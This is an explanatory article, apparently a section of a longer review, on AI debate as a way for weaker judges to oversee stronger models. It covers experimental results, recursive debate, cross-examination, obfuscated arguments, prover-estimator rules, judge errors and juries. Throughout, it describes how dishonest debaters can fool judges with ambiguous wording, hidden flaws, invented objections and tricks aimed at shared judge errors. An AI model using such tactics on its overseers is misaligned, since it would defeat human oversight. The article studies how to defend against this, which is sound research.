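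$$F_1=\frac{2h}{2h+f+m}$$

Here $h$ is the number of times the judge gives a verdict correctly, $f$ is the number of times it gives that verdict wrongly, and $m$ is the number of times it should have given that verdict but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "right" and "wrong". If 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but it scores 0.82 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

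The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy in hundredths of macro-F1. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, such as tracing a program step by step, when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (95% interval) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
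| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to verify. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. With the Gemini models, for example, the share of verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell from 18.3% to 8.3%.

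One programming task shows what a useful criticism looks like. The program had to build a tree, a set of $n$ points that branch out from a root. Each point has a size, which counts the point itself and everything that branches from it, and the sizes had to add up to a given total. The program was supposed to refuse impossible totals, but it set its lower limit at $n$, which was too low. When the judge heard only the proposer, it went through the examples in the task, added a trivial one, and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the total can never be less than $2n-1$. The judge then worked through its own case with three points, whose sizes must be at least 3, 1 and 1, for a total of at least 5. The program accepted a total of 3, so the judge changed its verdict.

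In another debate, a three-line program should have printed 1 for an input of 0 but printed 4. The critic identified that input but misstated the output. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table that gave the program a special rule for 0, then dismissed the criticism with 99% confidence. The judge could have seen that the program had no such rule by reading its three lines.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general law. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which condition matters. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models. Another AI model read the transcripts to decide whether the judges had checked anything, and no person has verified its labels.

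In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A judge who just believed a good critic would get the same result, so the scores alone don't show that checking produced the gain. Believing the critic was also safer here than usual, because the critic had no assigned side and nobody had trained it to win.

Critics sometimes objected to correct answers, in about 1% or 2% of the logic debates but 3% to 11% of the code debates. The researchers say this is because an invented rule for a puzzle visibly clashes with the examples, while an invented account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge that isn't running the program. A layperson would be in that position with most technical objections, unless the debaters could reduce them to something simpler.

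### Working a dispute down to a simple question

In a recursive debate, the debaters keep splitting the disputed claim into smaller parts, as in the prime-counting example. Buhl and colleagues note that the human judge has to decide only the last and smallest question.

The balcony debate got stuck on whether engineers' rules allow the weight of the tub to be averaged over empty floor. Suppose that Alice now has to split her case into parts and defend whichever part Bob chooses. She makes three claims:

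- A load may be averaged over the whole of a continuous slab.
- This balcony is a continuous slab.
- The tub's weight, averaged over the slab, is under 400 kilograms per square metre.

A layperson can't judge the claim about averaging, so Bob instead disputes the claim that the slab is continuous. He points to a line on the builder's drawing labelled "movement joint", which divides the balcony into parts 2.5 and 1.5 metres wide. Alice accepts that a load can't be averaged across such a joint. The tub is two metres wide, so it fits only on the larger part, which is five square metres. Even by Alice's averaging rule, the load is then 2,300 kilograms divided by five, or 460 kilograms per square metre, which is over the limit.

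The judge had to find a line on a drawing and do one division. The judge still had to trust that loads don't cross the joint, but Alice didn't deny this, even though she had a strong incentive to.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from programming. A reviewer claims that part of a program returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to one step, then to how some ready-made code used in that step behaves, and finally to whether the documentation describes the installed version. A person can check which version is installed without understanding the program.

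In theory, the judge needs to look at very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any question debate can decide, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. Making the problem a thousand times larger adds only about ten bits, times a constant. But the proof assumes ideal debaters, who always find the false part.

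### Cross-examination

When a claim is split into parts, a dishonest debater can change what a word means from one part to the next. Alice might use "the limit" to mean an average over the slab in one part and a limit on each square metre in another, depending on which suits her. UK AISI reports that Barnes and Christiano saw debaters win through ambiguous language in OpenAI's experiments with people, and proposed cross-examination as a remedy.

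Cross-examination is possible because a developer can save a copy of an AI system at any moment. Bob can question a copy of Alice saved earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what Alice has said since then, so it can't choose the answer that would help her now. If the copy says the limit applies to each square metre and Alice says it is an average, the judge can see the contradiction without knowing any engineering.

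Buhl and colleagues note that, with perfect play, cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, is probably much larger than PSPACE. In practice, a debater who tells the same false story every time will pass cross-examination. The method is also hard to test with human debaters, because nobody can return a person to an earlier state of mind. UK AISI lists confirming its benefit in experiments with people as an open task.

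### Machine-checked proof

The speaker's standing doesn't matter when a computer can check the argument. In a formal proof, each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step. A proof that passes is equally good whether it came from a famous mathematician or from a model that often makes unsupported claims.

The judge still has to know that the computer checked the right thing. A formal statement can differ subtly from the original question, and a layperson may be unable to read it. Tests for computer code have the same weakness. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* ran debates on a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks and used AI models to review the tasks. The models found flaws in the description or tests of 646. One description asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January,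 that makes ten dates, but the test required nine, so it rejected correct programs that the judge had approved.

Many questions can't be put in a form a machine can check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a social science project in which a researcher might calculate hundreds of statistics and report only the most surprising one. Recognising that as misconduct takes human judgment. In the balcony example, a computer could confirm the division but not that the builder followed the drawing.

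### Obfuscated arguments

Splitting a dispute works only if the honest debater can find the false part. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a failure that had come up in their experiments, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Alice claims that a very long number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that it has factors, but there is no known fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but he can only guess which. Alice splits the range he picks into smaller ones and he picks again. After a few rounds, he has almost certainly picked a range where her claim is true.

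In the original example of counting primes below a billion, Bob could always name the false half because the theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power. Without that power, the judge sees Alice meet every challenge while Bob insists that something is wrong but can't say what. The judge can't tell an honest critic who can't find the flaw from a bluffer who has made one up, and so must again decide whom to trust. A quick test would settle the dispute in this example, but most arguments have no such test.

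An earlier remedy requires the debaters to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. This prevents them from hiding a flaw, but it gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that most of the argument never has to be written.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules, under which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, states how probable it is that each part is true. Alice then picks a part for which she thinks his probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. A person decides the last question. Apart from a multiplier that increases each round, Alice's reward for a round is

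$$a\,(v-p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability, and $a$ is 1 if Alice calls it too low and −1 if she calls it too high. In the last round, $v$ is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. In earlier rounds, $v$ comes from the probabilities that Bob gives to the smaller parts of the same claim, so he loses by contradicting himself. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. If he gives a claim a probability of 30% and Alice says that this is too low, she gains 0.7 if the claim proves true and loses 0.3 if it proves false.

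Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. To gain anything, Alice has to pick a part where he is badly wrong, but she will probably pick a true one, where he is off by only 0.1. After another ten-way split, he will probably be off by only about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. Bob only has to express the right amount of doubt, and the judge never has to decide whether he is bluffing.

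For this to work, an honest Alice must know the answer to every part of her argument, and the argument must be stable. If each part has a probability of at most $\delta$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le\rho\,\delta$$

for some fairly small number $\rho$. Suppose a conclusion about a drug depends on what most published studies found, and two-thirds of them support it. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so $\rho$ is 4. In a chain of twenty deductions that all have to hold, a single error is enough, and $\rho$ is 20.

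If an honest Alice can find only an unstable argument, she loses even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules can't distinguish sound unstable arguments from unsound ones. They also had to correct an error in their main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. Nobody had tested the rules in an experiment when UK AISI wrote its research agenda.

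Li and colleagues published a simpler version in October 2026, in which Bob either disputes one part of Alice's argument or objects that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her claim, one mistake would reverse the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, she loses for relying on such an argument. If she says that two-thirds of the papers support her claim and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counted don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one of them at random.

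If the argument has three levels like this, a single debate has a one in 64 chance of exposing her, and about 190 debates have a 95% chance. Checking everything would mean examining nearly a million claims. The new rules also make honesty the best strategy on every question, whereas the 2025 version guaranteed this only on average. Li and colleagues prove that no other rules can do much better without assumptions about how people reach their judgments.

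A lay judge could use the idea without the rest of the procedure by asking how many parts of an argument would have to be wrong for its conclusion to fail.

### When the person deciding the last question is wrong

These guarantees assume that the person at the end answers correctly. Geoffrey Irving has proposed a way to allow for some mistakes when nobody knows where they are. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes, but the set must be small:

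$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(R(x)=1\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $R(x)=1$ means that question $x$ is in Bob's set, $\mu$ describes how often each question comes up, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of errors to allow for. If $\varepsilon$ is 2%, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive wrong answers to any 2% of questions. If her argument relies on jargon misleading the judge on a few questions, Bob can defeat it by putting those questions in his set. This result holds for debaters of unlimited ability, and Irving is unsure how much of it carries over to real ones.

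The main difficulty in measuring how often judges are wrong is deciding which questions to count. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters who want to win will steer towards that 1%. In an extreme case, a judge could have an excellent record on ordinary questions and still be wrong in nearly every debate. Developers could instead count the questions that come up in debates between trained systems, which they can observe, but they would then need to know how often people get those unusual questions wrong.

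One reader of the proposal raised the opposite problem. If $\mu$ covers a vast range of questions, only a tiny fraction of them bear on any one dispute, so Bob could override all the relevant ones and defeat an honest Alice.

Nobody has an answer key from which to calculate $\varepsilon$ either. Irving suggests having teams with more expertise and time answer some of the questions, or raising $\varepsilon$ until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. The second method would show how much error the system can allow for while remaining useful, which may be less than people actually make.

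### Juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that regular errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury might reduce the danger. Carro and colleagues, who summarise the argument, tested some of its predictions in experiments with panels.

A jury that decides by majority is harder to fool than a single judge when a trick works on a minority of people, but easier to fool when it works on most. Suppose a trick fools 30% of people. It would fool a single randomly chosen judge 30% of the time, the majority of a three-person jury 22% of the time, and the majority of a nine-person jury 10% of the time. If the trick fools 60% of people, it would succeed 65% of the time with three jurors and 73% with nine. Training against a jury would therefore favour tricks that work on most people. If an expert manner impresses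 most laypeople, adding more laypeople to the jury makes it more likely to be fooled.

Voudouris and colleagues likewise predict that a majority vote will preserve errors that the jurors share. AI judges share many errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Human juries may do better because people differ more, and voting did help Carro's participants a little. But the debaters in that experiment defended fixed statements, so they couldn't look for claims that the jurors were likely to get wrong, which Voudouris and colleagues consider the crucial test. They also leave open how much extra weight to give confident jurors, how varied a jury should be, whether jurors should confer, and whether to mix people and AI models.

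### Checklists, training and hidden credentials

A simpler approach is to tell judges what to check. Researchers have tried this in debates with AI judges, with mixed results. In the 2026 experiment, researchers told the judges of code to trace an example themselves, treat the proposer's defence as biased, call an answer wrong only if they found an input on which it failed, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. When they removed these instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy and stayed about the same in debate. The gpt-oss-20B judge fell from 0.79 to 0.73 in debate, partly because more of its verdicts were in a format the software couldn't read.

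The instruction to look for errors may have encouraged some judges to invent them. In one debate, both debaters correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge claimed the program would overwrite the last item in a list, even though the line above the one the judge quoted prevented this. The researchers suggest instead asking judges to name the check that would best distinguish between the two sides, but they haven't tested this.

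Kenton and colleagues told their mathematics judge to mark Alice's solution incorrect if she relied on an advanced theorem or a published paper without proving the result, and warned it that she might cite results that don't exist. An American court similarly refuses to accept an expert's bare assertion. The judge also had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but it became less reliable as Alice trained without a critic. A lay judge could apply the rule about citations, but would often reject right answers whose proofs are too long or difficult to include.

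Training might help human judges more than a list of instructions. Khan and colleagues trained the judges in their story experiment, but no one appears to have compared trained and untrained judges on the same debates. Experience alone may not be enough, since people who had judged debates before did no better on the detective stories. Feedback may matter more, as it did in the experiment on estimating strangers' weights. Judges could train on debates with known answers and learn after each one whether they were right.

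Another option is to remove credentials before the judge reads the debate. No debate experiment seems to have tested this, although studies that swap the labels on two texts show that AI judges often respond to the labels. The judge would lose nothing if "I am a structural engineer" were deleted, because either debater could say it. Jargon is harder to remove. Another model could rewrite both sides in plain language, but the judge would have to trust it not to change the meaning.

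Deciding whether to delete citations is even harder, because a reference to the building code may lead the judge to something they can check. Deleting the reference would also stop Bob from showing that Alice had invented a clause.
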